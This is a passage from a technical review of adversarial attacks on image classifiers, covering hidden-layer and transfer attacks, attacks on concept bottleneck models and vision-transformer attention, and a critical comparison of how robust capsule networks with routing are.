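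Sabour and colleagues tested whether the linear account of adversarial examples could explain this. They replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image and solved the same problem. The resulting images kept at least 80% of the original distance to the guide, while the full attack removed at least half of it, even in quite early layers. So the gradient at the source predicts changes poorly over the whole distance, as it did for the label loss on ImageNet, though the network may still be roughly linear over shorter steps.

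They then repeated the attack on networks with random weights. The table gives the distance between the altered image and the guide as a fraction of the original distance between source and guide, at ε = 10/255. Conv2 and Norm2 are early layers. In the orthonormal version, the random weight vectors are perpendicular and of equal length.

| Layer | Trained | Random, orthonormal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
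| Conv2 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Norm2 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| FC7 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

At FC7, the attack worked as well on an untrained orthonormal network as on the trained one. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the structure of deep networks, rather than what they learn, may be partly responsible. Non-robust features learned from the data cannot explain the result on the untrained network, which had learned nothing. But the experiment shows only that hidden activity is easy to steer, because an untrained network's labels are not meaningful in the first place.

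The attack was less reliable on small images. With LeNet, it worked on some MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, but others needed such a large bound that traces of the guide became visible. It also often failed at FC7 on a network retrained to recognise photographic styles, although attacks on that network's class scores worked easily.

*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) points out that the target representation can be any list of values, not only one taken from a real image. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) used representation matching against a classifier that labels an image by comparing its hidden activity with that of training images. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images at ε = 0.3 and 70.0% of SVHN images at ε = 0.1. Many of the successes hardly count as evasion, because the altered digits looked ambiguous to people or had turned into the target digit.

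### Hidden layers and transfer

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, made iterative attacks less prone to overfit the substitute model by changing the objective halfway through. Their attack first runs an ordinary method such as BIM for ten steps, which produces an image x′. It then records how far x′ moved each unit in a chosen layer:

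aᵢ = hᵢ(x′) − hᵢ(x)

Finally, it returns to the original image and takes ten gradient-sign steps that increase Σ aᵢ·hᵢ(x + δ). This sum is the general objective with a weight on each unit. The steps push the hidden activity as far as possible in the direction BIM found, without requiring the same pixels to change.

Huang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 to make perturbations with ε = 0.015, then tested them on three other networks. The table shows accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

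| Network | BIM, 20 steps | BIM, 10 steps, then hidden layer, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (white-box) | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| SENet-18 | 44.4% | 27.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 45.8% | 27.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 58.6% | 35.8% |

The hidden-layer attack was slightly weaker than BIM on ResNet-18, the network it was made for, but much stronger on the other networks. When Huang and colleagues chose a later layer, the attack was stronger than BIM on ResNet-18 too, lowering accuracy to 1.8%. They suspect this is because the objective is simpler and therefore easier to optimise, but they did not test that directly.

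They attribute the improved transfer to two changes in later layers. The direction found by BIM comes closer to the direction that fools many networks at once, and the rest of the network behaves more like a linear function. In the last few layers, however, the network's decision boundary becomes more linear than the boundary that different networks share, so the attack becomes specific to one network again. An intermediate layer therefore works best. To test the explanation about BIM's direction, they started from a perturbation that already fooled all four networks. This improved the attack most in the early layers, where BIM's direction had been poorest.

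Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, found a weakness in the two-stage design. The final hidden activity inevitably drifts away from the direction recorded in the first stage. Their version looks for a good direction and a large change at the same time.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) chose the weights differently in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. Their method, FIA, makes 30 copies of the image and blacks out a random 30% of the pixels in each. For each hidden output, it calculates how fast the correct class's logit changes with that output in every copy, and uses the average as the weight. The attack then lowers the weighted sum of the hidden outputs using MI-FGSM steps, which suppresses outputs that support the correct class and raises those that count against it.

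The reasoning is that different networks rely on many of the same patterns in an object, but each also uses patterns of its own. Blacking out scattered pixels leaves the object's overall shape and texture intact, so the derivatives for shared patterns should be similar in every copy. The derivatives for network-specific patterns should vary between copies and mostly cancel when averaged. In a comparison of three objectives, the averaged weights clearly beat both the weights from a single clean image and no weights.

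These are the success rates on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 16/255 and perturbations made on Inception v3. The attack in the middle row moves the hidden activity as far from its original values as it can.

| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 41.6% | 29.7% | 38.6% |
| Largest change in hidden activity | 90.2% | 60.3% | 31.8% | 38.5% |
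| FIA | 98.3% | 83.5% | 64.9% | 71.4% |

On an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, FIA succeeded on 54.9% of images and MI-FGSM on 17.5%. The middle row shows that damage to a hidden layer is not enough by itself, because much of the change may fall on units that matter little to other networks. Unlike the attack in that row, FIA needs the correct label to calculate its weights.

The earlier *FDA* (2019) chose S more crudely, by suppressing outputs above the average activity and raising those below it. Wang, Guo and colleagues found that FDA transferred worse than FIA in every comparison. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a successor to FIA that estimates each unit's importance more accurately.

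### Changing the concepts but keeping the label

Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts that people can name, such as "black wings", and then calculate the label from those predictions alone. Unlike hidden units in most networks, these concepts have an agreed meaning, so a user can read them as an explanation of the label. This gives an attacker a reason to change the concepts even if the label stays the same.

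Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) designed three attacks of this kind in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*. Erasure removes a concept the model had detected, introduction adds concepts it had not, and confounding does both. Each attack's objective sums concept scores over a chosen set, as in J, and includes a second term meant to keep the label fixed. The attacker takes gradient-sign steps and stops if the label changes.

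The attacker now wants to change the concepts by a large amount while keeping the weighted total of those changes below the gap in the flip condition. The attack on image B in the earlier example, which failed to change the label, would count as a success. In one of Sinha and colleagues' examples, an attack on a knee X-ray greatly raises the model's estimate of bone spurs but leaves its overall grade for the severity of arthritis the same. A doctor who trusted the explanation might treat a problem that the patient does not have.

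They tested 500 images from each of three datasets: a version of MNIST with 12 concepts, bird photographs with 112 concepts, and knee X-rays with 10. They left out images that the model had misclassified or whose concepts it had predicted poorly. The table gives the share of targeted concepts that the erasure attack changed.

| Model | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and label trained together | 67% | 66% | 62% |
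| Concepts trained first, then label | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Adversarial training on concepts | 18% | 23% | 1% |
| Trained together, attack without the concept term | 4% | 1% | 0% |

The last row shows that concepts rarely change unless the attacker aims at them. Training concepts and label together made the concepts easier to attack, perhaps because the model learned accidental links between them. Adversarial training helped a lot, but the error rate for bird labels was 28%, compared with 19% for the ordinary jointly trained model. The perturbation bounds were 0.2 for birds, 30 for digits and 10 for X-rays, evidently on different pixel scales, so the three columns are not directly comparable.

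*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes the reverse attack, a version of PGD that changes the label but leaves the concept predictions as they were. When a pixel change is about to alter a predicted concept, the attack shrinks or reverses that change. This can work even when the label depends only on concepts, because concept scores are continuous. Many scores can shift slightly without any of them crossing the threshold for "present", and the weighted sum of these shifts can still be large enough to change the label.

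*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) finds that standard concept bottleneck models are still highly vulnerable to attacks on their concepts. It reports large improvements from a training penalty that keeps the concept predictions stable, with little loss of accuracy.

### How far a wrong concept spreads

The effect of a wrong concept on the label depends on how the model combines its concepts. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, studied a model that recognises attributes such as colour and shape, then passes their probabilities to a separate model of how attributes and classes are related. To calculate the probability of a class, the full model multiplies the probability of each combination of attributes by the probability of the class given that combination, then adds up the products.

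Chen and Zhao proved that if the attributes are independent given the image, an attack cannot change the class probabilities by more than the sum of the changes in the attribute probabilities. This is because the class probability is a weighted average of fixed numbers, and the attacker can affect only the weights. A linear readout has no such limit, because a large weight in the readout can turn a small change in a concept into a large change in a class score.

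They conclude that robustness depends only on the part that recognises attributes. Their proof does not establish this, because it puts an upper limit on the damage without showing that every way of combining attributes is equally vulnerable. Their improved model, RNPC, uses the same recogniser as the original but resists attack better. It groups each class's usual attribute combinations with similar ones. For instance, if an attack makes a red no-entry sign look blue, the combination "blue, circle, slash" still counts towards "no entry" because only one attribute is wrong.

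In one test, each image contained five MNIST digits side by side, and the task was to give their sum. Chen and Zhao used PGD with an L∞ bound of 0.11 to attack the prediction of a single digit. The original model's accuracy on the sum fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. However, Chen and Zhao had restricted the dataset so that combinations with different sums differed in all five digits, and real classes may not be so far apart. With that separation, an image with two wrong digits was still closest to the right group, much as an error-correcting code can repair a few wrong symbols.

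Attacking more digits within the same bound lowered accuracy further for every model, even though the attack changed each prediction less. RNPC's advantage tended to shrink once the number of attacked digits exceeded what the grouping could correct.

On traffic signs, an attack on one attribute spread to others. Every diamond-shaped sign in the dataset was white, so the recogniser could use the shape as evidence of the colour, and a perturbation aimed at one could affect both. When the attack spread, RNPC did no better than the original model. Adversarial training on randomly chosen attributes reduced the spread and made both models more robust. All these attacks targeted the attributes, but an attacker who differentiated the final class probability could find the most damaging mixture of attributes, so the figures may overstate resistance to label attacks.

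### Redirecting attention

A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a list of numbers called a token. In each attention layer, the model computes a query and a key from every token. It compares each query with every key by taking their dot product, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights. These weights determine how much information each token receives from the others.

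Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, found that ordinary attacks make little use of attention weights. An attention layer's output depends on the weights and the values they multiply, so the gradient has a part for each. In the transformers they examined, the part through the weights was typically about twenty times smaller, because the softmax is nearly flat when one score dominates. An attack on the label therefore treats the weights almost as constants, although changing them could do great damage.

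Their attack targets the attention dot products before the softmax. It replaces one small square of the image with a pattern and uses PGD to increase the dot products between the other tokens' queries and that square's key, so those tokens get most of their information from the pattern. The square is visible and its pixels can have any value, so this threat model differs from one that allows a small change to every pixel.

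Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 16 × 16 pixel pattern in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images. The pattern covered 0.5% of each image, or 0.17% for the higher-resolution model. The table gives accuracy under PGD with momentum. In the last column, the attack adds a term for the attention of the class token, which the model uses to choose the label. DeiT-B has much the same design as ViT-B but was trained differently.

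| Model | No attack | Label loss | Label loss and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, higher resolution | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |

Another recent attack targeted the attention weights after the softmax. With the same patch position and optimiser, it left ViT-B with 17.5% accuracy and DeiT-B with 52.9%, so it was weaker than the label loss alone. This supports the softmax explanation, because both attention attacks try to redirect attention, but only this one has to differentiate through the flat part of the softmax.

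*Attention Hijacking* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that answer questions about images. The attack alters the image until the answer depends mostly on the image and hardly on the question, so the same altered image still works when the user asks a different question.

Lovisotto and colleagues also tried dropping the label loss. They attacked DETR, a transformer that finds objects in photographs, and measured its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well it locates and names them. On one version, a 64 × 64 pattern optimised only to attract attention lowered the score from 54.4 to 2.1, while the ordinary loss lowered it to 31.8. On another version, with a 48 × 48 pattern, the attention objective left a score of 32.6 and the ordinary loss left 27.7. Using both together lowered the score more than the ordinary loss alone in all twelve combinations of model and pattern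 size, although each test covered only 100 images.

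## Standard attacks on capsule networks with routing

A capsule is a group of units that together encode whether an entity is present in the image and what its properties are, such as its position, angle or thickness. An ordinary hidden unit outputs a single number, so it can record only how strongly a pattern appears. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, introduced the design from which most later capsule networks descend. (Sabour had earlier led the work on matching another image's hidden activity.)

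### From pixels to votes

Their network for MNIST digits has three layers. The first is an ordinary convolutional layer with 256 filters. The second contains the primary capsules, which represent small parts of the image. There are 32 kinds of primary capsule at each position on a 6 × 6 grid, making 1,152 capsules of eight numbers each. The third layer has ten output capsules, one per digit, with 16 numbers each.

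Every primary capsule predicts what every output capsule should contain. These predictions are called votes. If uᵢ is the output of primary capsule i, its vote for output capsule j is

ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ

The network learns the matrix Wᵢⱼ in training, and the matrix can encode how a part relates to a whole. For instance, a capsule that detects a slanted stroke could predict the position and slant of the 7 containing it. If the whole digit tilts, the votes from its parts should tilt together and still agree.

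### One round of routing

Most of the 11,520 votes are useless, because a stroke that belongs to a 7 also produces votes for the other nine digits. Routing is a repeated calculation that gives more weight to votes that agree with each other. Each round has three steps.

1. A softmax turns the routing scores bᵢⱼ, which all start at 0, into weights, so that each primary capsule's weights add up to 1: cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ)
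2. Each output capsule adds up its weighted votes and squashes the total: sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼûᵢⱼ, then vⱼ = squash(sⱼ)
3. Votes that point the same way as the result gain score: bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + ûᵢⱼ·vⱼ

Squashing keeps the direction of sⱼ but changes its length to ‖sⱼ‖² / (1 + ‖sⱼ‖²), which is always below 1. A length of 10 becomes about 0.99, and a length of 0.1 becomes about 0.01. The final length of an output capsule serves as the probability that its digit is present. The ten lengths need not add up to 1, because an image can contain two digits.

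Suppose there are two primary capsules and two output capsules, A and B, and each vote has two numbers.

| | Vote for A | Vote for B |
|---|---|---|
| Primary capsule 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Primary capsule 2 | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |

The votes for A agree, while the votes for B point in opposite directions. In the first round, every weight is 0.5, so the total for A is (2, 0), which squashes to a length of 4/5 = 0.80. The total for B is (0, 0.5), which squashes to 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. The score of each vote for A then rises by 2 × 0.80 = 1.6. For B, the score of capsule 1's vote rises by 0.4, and the score of capsule 2's falls by 0.2.

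In the second round, capsule 1 therefore gives A a weight of 0.77 and capsule 2 gives it 0.86. The length of A rises to 0.91 and the length of B falls to 0.09.

Sabour and colleagues recommend three rounds of routing. With three rounds, their network had a test error of 0.25% on MNIST, compared with 0.29% with one round and 0.39% for a convolutional network with about four times as many parameters.

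### EM routing

*Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) gives each capsule an activation probability to represent presence and a separate 4 × 4 matrix to represent pose. A capsule votes on the pose of each higher capsule by multiplying its own pose matrix by a learned one. Routing treats the votes as points and each higher capsule as a cluster, and fits the clusters by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The first computes the weighted mean and variance of the votes assigned to each higher capsule, and the second reassigns every vote according to how well it fits each cluster. A higher capsule becomes active if enough votes form a tight cluster, and the mean of that cluster becomes its pose. This measure of agreement distinguishes a good match from a very good one better than the dot product used in earlier routing. On smallNORB,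 a set of greyscale photographs of toys in five classes, the network had a test error of 1.8% with 310,000 parameters, compared with 5.2% for a convolutional network with 4.2 million parameters.

### Why agreement might resist an attack

FGSM works on ordinary networks because many tiny changes add up in a weighted sum. A capsule responds when separate predictions agree, which Hinton and colleagues call "high-dimensional coincidence filtering". Each prediction consists of sixteen numbers, so predictions rarely match by accident. If a perturbation made a few parts look like parts of the wrong object, their predictions would probably scatter, and routing would give them little weight.

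*Self-Routing Capsule Networks* (Hahn, Pyeon and Kim, 2019) describes this as a noise filter and suggests a second source of robustness. Each capsule uses its own part of the feature space, so a layer of capsules resembles an ensemble of weak models whose errors partly cancel.

These arguments apply better to random noise than to a white-box attack. All the votes depend on the same pixels through matrices the attacker knows, so the attacker can calculate which pixel changes would make many votes agree on the wrong class. Routing would then strengthen the false agreement, as it strengthened A in the example. An explicit pose does not prevent this unless something checks the pose against the image, as reconstruction-based defences try to do.

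### Turning capsule lengths into logits

A gradient-sign attack needs a loss that is differentiable with respect to the pixels. Every step of routing is differentiable, so backpropagation can pass through all the rounds. The remaining difficulty is that the network outputs lengths, while cross-entropy is computed from logits.

The simplest solution is to use the logarithm of each length as the logit. The softmax undoes the logarithm, so the probability of class k becomes ‖vₖ‖ / Σⱼ‖vⱼ‖, its share of the total length. The FGSM perturbation is then

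δ = ε·sign(∇ₓ[−log(‖v_y‖ / Σⱼ‖vⱼ‖)])

BIM and PGD use the same loss, with the usual small steps and clipping. The survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022) includes the same logarithm in the objective of an attack on votes.

The training loss would be a poor substitute. Sabour and colleagues train with a margin loss, which penalises the correct capsule only if its length is below 0.9 and the others only if theirs are above 0.1. In the two-capsule example, the lengths after the second round are 0.91 and 0.09, so if A is correct, the margin loss and its gradient are exactly zero, and an attack that follows the gradient has no direction in which to change the image. With the logarithm, the probability of A is 0.91, the loss is about 0.10, and the gradient is not zero.

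Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, used a different conversion. Their logit is arctanh(2F − 1), where F is the length of a capsule, and this equals half the logarithm of F/(1 − F). For a squashed capsule, F/(1 − F) is ‖s‖², where s is the capsule's vector before squashing, so the logit is log ‖s‖. This conversion removes the squashing function, and the flat slope it creates for very active capsules, from the attacker's calculation.

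### The first white-box and black-box tests

Hinton and colleagues attacked their two smallNORB networks with FGSM and BIM. As ε grew, the capsule network lost accuracy much more slowly than the convolutional network, and targeted FGSM succeeded less often against it. Under untargeted FGSM, the capsule network's accuracy never fell below chance (20%), while the convolutional network's was already well below chance at ε = 0.2.

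They also checked for gradient masking. The capsule network's input gradient had a smaller share of zeros than the convolutional network's. Its entries were about 100 times smaller, but in an earlier defence that failed because of numerical problems, the difference was 16 orders of magnitude. A factor of 100 should not affect FGSM anyway, because the attack uses only the gradient's signs. However, these checks do not test whether the signs point in a useful direction.

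Two results from Hinton and colleagues suggest that the gradient signs were often unhelpful to the attack. An effective untargeted attack moves images away from the correct class, so with a large enough ε it should push accuracy far below chance, as it did for the convolutional network. The capsule network's accuracy levelled off at 20%, which looks more like the effect of noise. In the black-box test, adversarial images made on one convolutional network were tried on the capsule network and on a second convolutional network, and the capsule network did not do noticeably better. If its decision boundary were further from the images, perturbations made on another network should also have crossed it less often.

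The 20% floor did not hold in another test. *Increasing the adversarial robustness and explainability of capsule networks with γ-capsules* (2018) reports that under FGSM on smallNORB, a network with EM routing kept 28.38% accuracy at ε = 0.1 and 14.37% at ε = 0.5. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, accuracy was 1.96% with EM routing, 25.16% with dynamic routing, and 73.49% with a third routing method proposed in the paper. The comparison included no convolutional network, so it shows that capsule networks can fail under a single gradient step, but not whether they fail sooner than other designs.

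*Learning with Capsules* reports that a capsule network with dynamic routing kept 17.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 0% for convolutional networks, but that an attack on the votes reduced the capsule network's accuracy to 4.83%.

### Four attacks at equal accuracy

Michels and colleagues compared the two designs more fairly by matching their clean accuracy. On each of four datasets, the capsule and convolutional networks had accuracies within 0.3 percentage points of each other, at 88% to 99%. The researchers then measured how large a perturbation each attack needed.

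The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a change with a small L2 norm that makes the network predict a chosen label, which here is a random wrong one. DeepFool accepts any wrong label. It treats the classifier as linear near the current image, steps to the nearest estimated boundary and repeats. The boundary attack, which uses no gradients, starts with a heavily perturbed image that the network misclassifies and moves it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. The universal attack uses averaged FGSM steps to build a single perturbation for many images, and stops when accuracy falls below 50%.

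The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbations, with the convolutional network first and the capsule network second.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.40 / 1.82 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.37 / 0.23 |
| Boundary | 3.07 / 3.26 | 1.24 / 0.93 | 2.42 / 1.88 | 1.38 / 0.72 |
| DeepFool | 1.07 / 2.02 | 0.31 / 0.55 | 0.41 / 0.80 | 0.23 / 0.16 |
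| Universal | 6.71 / 11.45 | 2.61 / 5.31 | 2.46 / 8.59 | 2.45 / 2.70 |

The capsule network needed the larger perturbation in nine of the sixteen comparisons, but seven of those nine came from DeepFool and the universal attack. Both attacks rely on the loss or the class scores being nearly linear. Under the other two attacks, the capsule network needed the larger perturbation only on MNIST.

DeepFool also appears to have worked badly on capsule networks. The smallest change that produces any wrong label cannot be larger than the smallest change that produces a particular one, so DeepFool's perturbations should be smaller than those of the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack. They always were on the convolutional networks, but on the capsule networks they were larger for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, which means that DeepFool missed smaller perturbations that the other attack could find. The two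 attacks used different random samples of 500 to 1,000 images, but that is unlikely to explain the same reversal on three datasets.

Michels and colleagues conclude that capsule networks are in general no harder to fool than convolutional networks. Their best evidence is the boundary attack, because gradient masking cannot affect it. On CIFAR-10, it fooled the capsule network with perturbations about half as large as those it needed for the convolutional network. They matched the networks by accuracy rather than number of parameters, and used different capsule designs for MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the results do not isolate the effect of capsules. The results do show that adding capsules and routing is not enough to make a network robust.

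### Two traffic signs

Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2019), in *CapsAttacks*, tested capsules with a greedy black-box attack on the German traffic signs of GTSRB. The attacker sees only the class probabilities. Each round works as follows:

1. In each colour channel, select the 100 pixels where the image varies most, because people are less likely to notice changes there.
2. Try raising and lowering each one, and record how far this closes the gap between the target class and the most probable other class.
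3. Multiply the improvement by the local variation, and change the 20 values with the highest results.

The attack stops when a weighted measure of the total change reaches a limit meant to mark the point where people would notice it. Like JSMA, it ranks pixels by usefulness, but it estimates their effects from queries instead of derivatives.

Marchisio and colleagues compared a three-layer capsule network with the five-layer LeNet and the nine-layer VGGNet on two images. On a 120 km/h sign, the attack fooled the capsule network after 13 rounds, within the limit, when it targeted the second most probable class. When it targeted the fifth most probable class, it reached the limit before fooling the network. The attack fooled LeNet after 6 rounds, also within the limit. Against VGGNet, it reached the limit after 3 rounds and succeeded only after 9. On a children-crossing sign, the attack reached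 the limit before fooling either the capsule network or VGGNet, and LeNet had misclassified the original image. Marchisio and colleagues concluded that the capsule network was more robust than LeNet but slightly less robust than VGGNet.

Two images are too few to rank the networks, and each network had a different target class. The starting probabilities also make the comparison unfair. The capsule network gave the 120 km/h sign a probability of 0.037 and the target 0.030, whereas VGGNet gave the sign 0.976 and its target 0.021. The attack therefore had to close a gap of about 0.007 for the capsule network and 0.955 for VGGNet.

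The low probabilities probably come from the way the software converted capsule lengths to probabilities. If it applied a softmax to the lengths without taking logarithms, no class out of 43 could score above e/(e + 42) = 0.061, even if its capsule had length 1 and all the others had length 0. All the probabilities Marchisio and colleagues report for this network are below that limit. They blamed low confidence and recommended changing the capsule algorithm to increase it, but changing how the probabilities were calculated might have been enough.

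In the journal version, *SeVuc*, Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2023) suggest that capsule and convolutional networks are calibrated differently, meaning that their probabilities relate differently to how often they are right. They also add a CIFAR-10 comparison of DeepCaps, an 18-layer capsule network, and a 20-layer ResNet. The two had almost identical clean accuracy (91.52% and 91.48%), but they found DeepCaps more robust.

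### Robustness to shifted and overlapping digits

The title of *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* is broader than the paper's evidence. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) tested how well networks recognise distorted or overlapping digits, and how compactly they represent properties such as rotation. They ran no adversarial attacks, and say that the contest between attacks and defences makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about adversarial robustness.

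Their results still matter to the dispute because they show how much the comparison depends on the choice of convolutional network. Sabour and colleagues had trained networks on ordinary digits and tested them on AffNIST, a set of rotated, stretched and shifted digits. Their capsule network scored 79%, and a convolutional network scored 66%. Gu and colleagues built a simpler convolutional network, which averages each feature over the whole image before classifying the image. It scored 94.11% with 5.3 million parameters, while the capsule network has 13.5 million at this image size. All three networks scored about 99.2% on undistorted digits.

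Routing lowered the capsule network's accuracy on this task from 81.81% to 79%. In a version where all primary capsules shared their matrices, it lowered accuracy from 93.55% to 90.07%.

Routing helped on overlapping digits, but a convolutional network with large filters still scored higher, 97.11% to 95.18%. A different convolutional network had won on AffNIST, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that no single one beat the capsule network at everything. These results don't measure how either design responds to a gradient-sign attack, but they weaken the expectation that agreement between parts makes recognition more stable, which was one reason to expect capsules to resist attack.

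### Evidence from FGSM and BIM

In self-routing, each capsule has a small learned network that sets its routing weights from its own output, so routing doesn't depend on agreement between capsules' votes. Hahn and colleagues replaced the last layers of a ResNet-20 with capsules that used self-routing, dynamic routing or EM routing. They compared these with two ordinary versions of the network under FGSM on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with ε = 0.1, and attacked only images that each network had classified correctly.

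The attack succeeded more often on both ordinary versions than on the capsule networks, and least often on those with self-routing. Adding capsules made self-routing more robust but did not reliably help the other two routing methods.

In the most important comparison, the single-layer self-routing network and one of the ordinary versions each have 0.9 million parameters. The EM-routing network also has 0.9 million, the dynamic-routing network has 5.8 million, and the other ordinary version has 0.3 million. All of them share the same underlying convolutional layers, so the difference in success rates seems to come from the final layers.

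The evidence is weak because Hahn and colleagues used only FGSM and, in an appendix, BIM. For pixels scaled to [0, 1], ε = 0.1 is about three times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and the success of a single step that large depends heavily on the gradient staying constant along it. The study can therefore show that self-routing makes one large gradient step less effective, but not that there are fewer misclassified images nearby. If the advantage is real, it also counts against the original explanation, since the most robust version did not use agreement between votes.

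*Interpretable Graph Capsule Networks for Object Recognition* (2020) repeated this kind of comparison with FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, at five bounds from 0.01 to 0.05. Capsule networks with all three routing methods were more robust overall than the convolutional networks, which the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled on every image at 0.05. Results from both attacks are better evidence than results from FGSM alone. However, the paper used a software toolbox's default attack settings for every model, and Michels and colleagues had found no such advantage on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of attack.

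*MSPCaps* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2025) takes capsules from three image resolutions and, in a single pass, weights their votes by how well the fine and coarse capsules agree. Hu and colleagues attacked two versions on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and ten-step BIM. The large version, with 10.9 million parameters, kept high accuracy as ε grew and did much better than the 2017 capsule network, which has 6.8 million. The small version, with 344,000, was less accurate than the 2017 network once ε passed 0.01, even though its clean accuracy was about 14 percentage points higher.

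Hu and colleagues attribute the small version's failure to its size, which is plausible, but the test did not vary size separately from the other differences. The results show that one capsule network can be more robust than another under these two attacks. They do not show whether capsule networks are more robust than convolutional networks, because the comparison did not include one.

### RobCaps

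*RobCaps* (Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues, 2023) made the broadest comparison, using PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack on three datasets. It compared DeepCaps with a ResNet-20 and with a convolutional network that matched DeepCaps in depth but had ordinary layers in place of capsules.

Under PGD, the result depended on the dataset.

| Dataset | ε | DeepCaps | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 1.20% | 86.78% |
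| GTSRB | 0.02 | 50.35% | 18.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 37.49% | 1.41% |

Marchisio and colleagues suggest that capsules help more as images become more complex. Consistent with this, the network of matching depth was less accurate than DeepCaps at every ε on GTSRB and CIFAR-10. Transferred PGD images gave the same pattern, as DeepCaps resisted images made on ResNet-20 better than ResNet-20 resisted images made on DeepCaps on those two datasets, but worse on MNIST. These transfer results make gradient masking less likely to explain the whole difference.

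They also tested what routing contributes by using one round of routing instead of three, which leaves all the routing weights equal, or by using self-routing in the last layer. The table gives the mean L2 size of the Carlini–Wagner perturbations, with the share of images that fooled the network in brackets.

| Network | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCaps, dynamic routing | 1.24 (86.8%) | 1.16 (98.8%) | 0.34 (100%) |
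| DeepCaps, equal weights | 1.62 (74.0%) | 1.27 (84.1%) | 0.46 (100%) |
| DeepCaps, self-routing | 2.28 (48.6%) | 1.02 (54.4%) | 0.52 (99.2%) |
| Convolutional, same depth | 0.95 (100%) | 0.59 (100%) | 0.23 (100%) |
| ResNet-20 | 0.94 (100%) | 0.34 (100%) | 0.12 (100%) |

Every version of DeepCaps took larger perturbations to fool than the convolutional networks, and removing dynamic routing made DeepCaps harder to attack. Marchisio and colleagues conclude that routing contributes little to robustness, and suggest that it can amplify mistaken agreements along with correct ones. Their PGD results are less clear. DeepCaps was slightly more robust with routing on MNIST, and they write that the version without routing lost accuracy faster on CIFAR-10, which does not fit their conclusion.

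The success rates on MNIST and GTSRB raise doubts about how the Carlini–Wagner attack was run, because it has no bound on the perturbation and so should reach 100%. Marchisio and colleagues stopped it after 10 iterations on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10. A rate of 48.6% probably means that the search ended too early, which may also explain the larger perturbations. The study did not include AutoAttack or the boundary attack, the latter of which gave Michels and colleagues their clearest result against capsules.

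Another problem is that ResNet-20 has fewer parameters than DeepCaps, as Marchisio and colleagues note. Hu and colleagues list 13.5 million for DeepCaps, while Hahn and colleagues count 0.3 million for a ResNet-20. The network of matching depth is a better control, and DeepCaps had a smaller advantage over it on CIFAR-10, at 0.34 to 0.23. This result is still the best evidence that capsules themselves, rather than routing, can make a network somewhat harder to attack.

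The practical advantage is modest. DeepCaps lost more than half its CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 0.005, less than a sixth of the usual limit of 8/255. Adversarial training with PGD helped it far more than any change of routing. This training raised the mean Carlini–Wagner perturbation on CIFAR-10 from 0.34 to 0.84, although the attack still fooled the adversarially trained network on 96.6% of images.

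## Attacking the votes inside a capsule network

An attack on a capsule network's outputs has to backpropagate through every round of routing. In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) measured how such an attack changes the votes, then designed one that targets the votes directly and bypasses routing.

They compared an ordinary ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, with a version whose last layer was replaced by 1,024 primary capsules of eight numbers each. These capsules vote on ten output capsules of 16 numbers each, using dynamic routing. The two networks had almost the same accuracy on clean images. The ordinary network scored 92.18% on CIFAR-10 and 94.46% on SVHN, and the capsule network scored 92.80% and 94.16%.

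### What an attack does to the votes

An output capsule points in the same direction as the weighted total of its votes, sⱼ. The length of that total is therefore

‖sⱼ‖ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ · ‖ûᵢⱼ‖ · cos θᵢⱼ

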